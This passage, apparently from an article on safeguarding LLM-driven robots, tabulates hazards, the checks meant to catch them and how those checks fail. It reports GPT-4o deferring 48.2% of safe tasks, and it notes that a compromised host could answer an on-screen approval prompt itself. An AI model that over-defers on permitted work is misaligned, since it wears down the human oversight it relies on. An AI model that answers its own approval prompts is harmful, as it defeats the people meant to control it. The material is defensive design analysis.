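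| The robot blocks an exit or leaves a blanket on a heater | A contextual check | The map is out of date |
| The robot brings someone a bottle with unknown contents | A contextual check that asks a person | The check doesn't notice that information is missing |
| The robot closes a valve or cuts the power that someone depends on | A person, with a lock or key switch | The person doesn't know who depends on it |

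Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests for help can overwhelm human operators. In the comparison with SafeGate, GPT-4o deferred 48.2% of the safe tasks, while SafeGate deferred 4.8%. At those rates, a robot with 50 safe tasks a day would ask about 24 unnecessary questions with GPT-4o and two or three with SafeGate. Someone who answers 24 a day will probably start to approve them without reading. False alarms from monitors have a similar effect. In a reply to Julio in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, another developer reports that their safety check triggers in about 4% of harmless episodes and asks anyone who offers such a check to publish this rate.

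A padlock or a cover that the gripper cannot open protects the oxygen valve better than an on-screen prompt, because a compromised host could answer the prompt itself. Whoever unlocks the valve should first check with the patient's carers.
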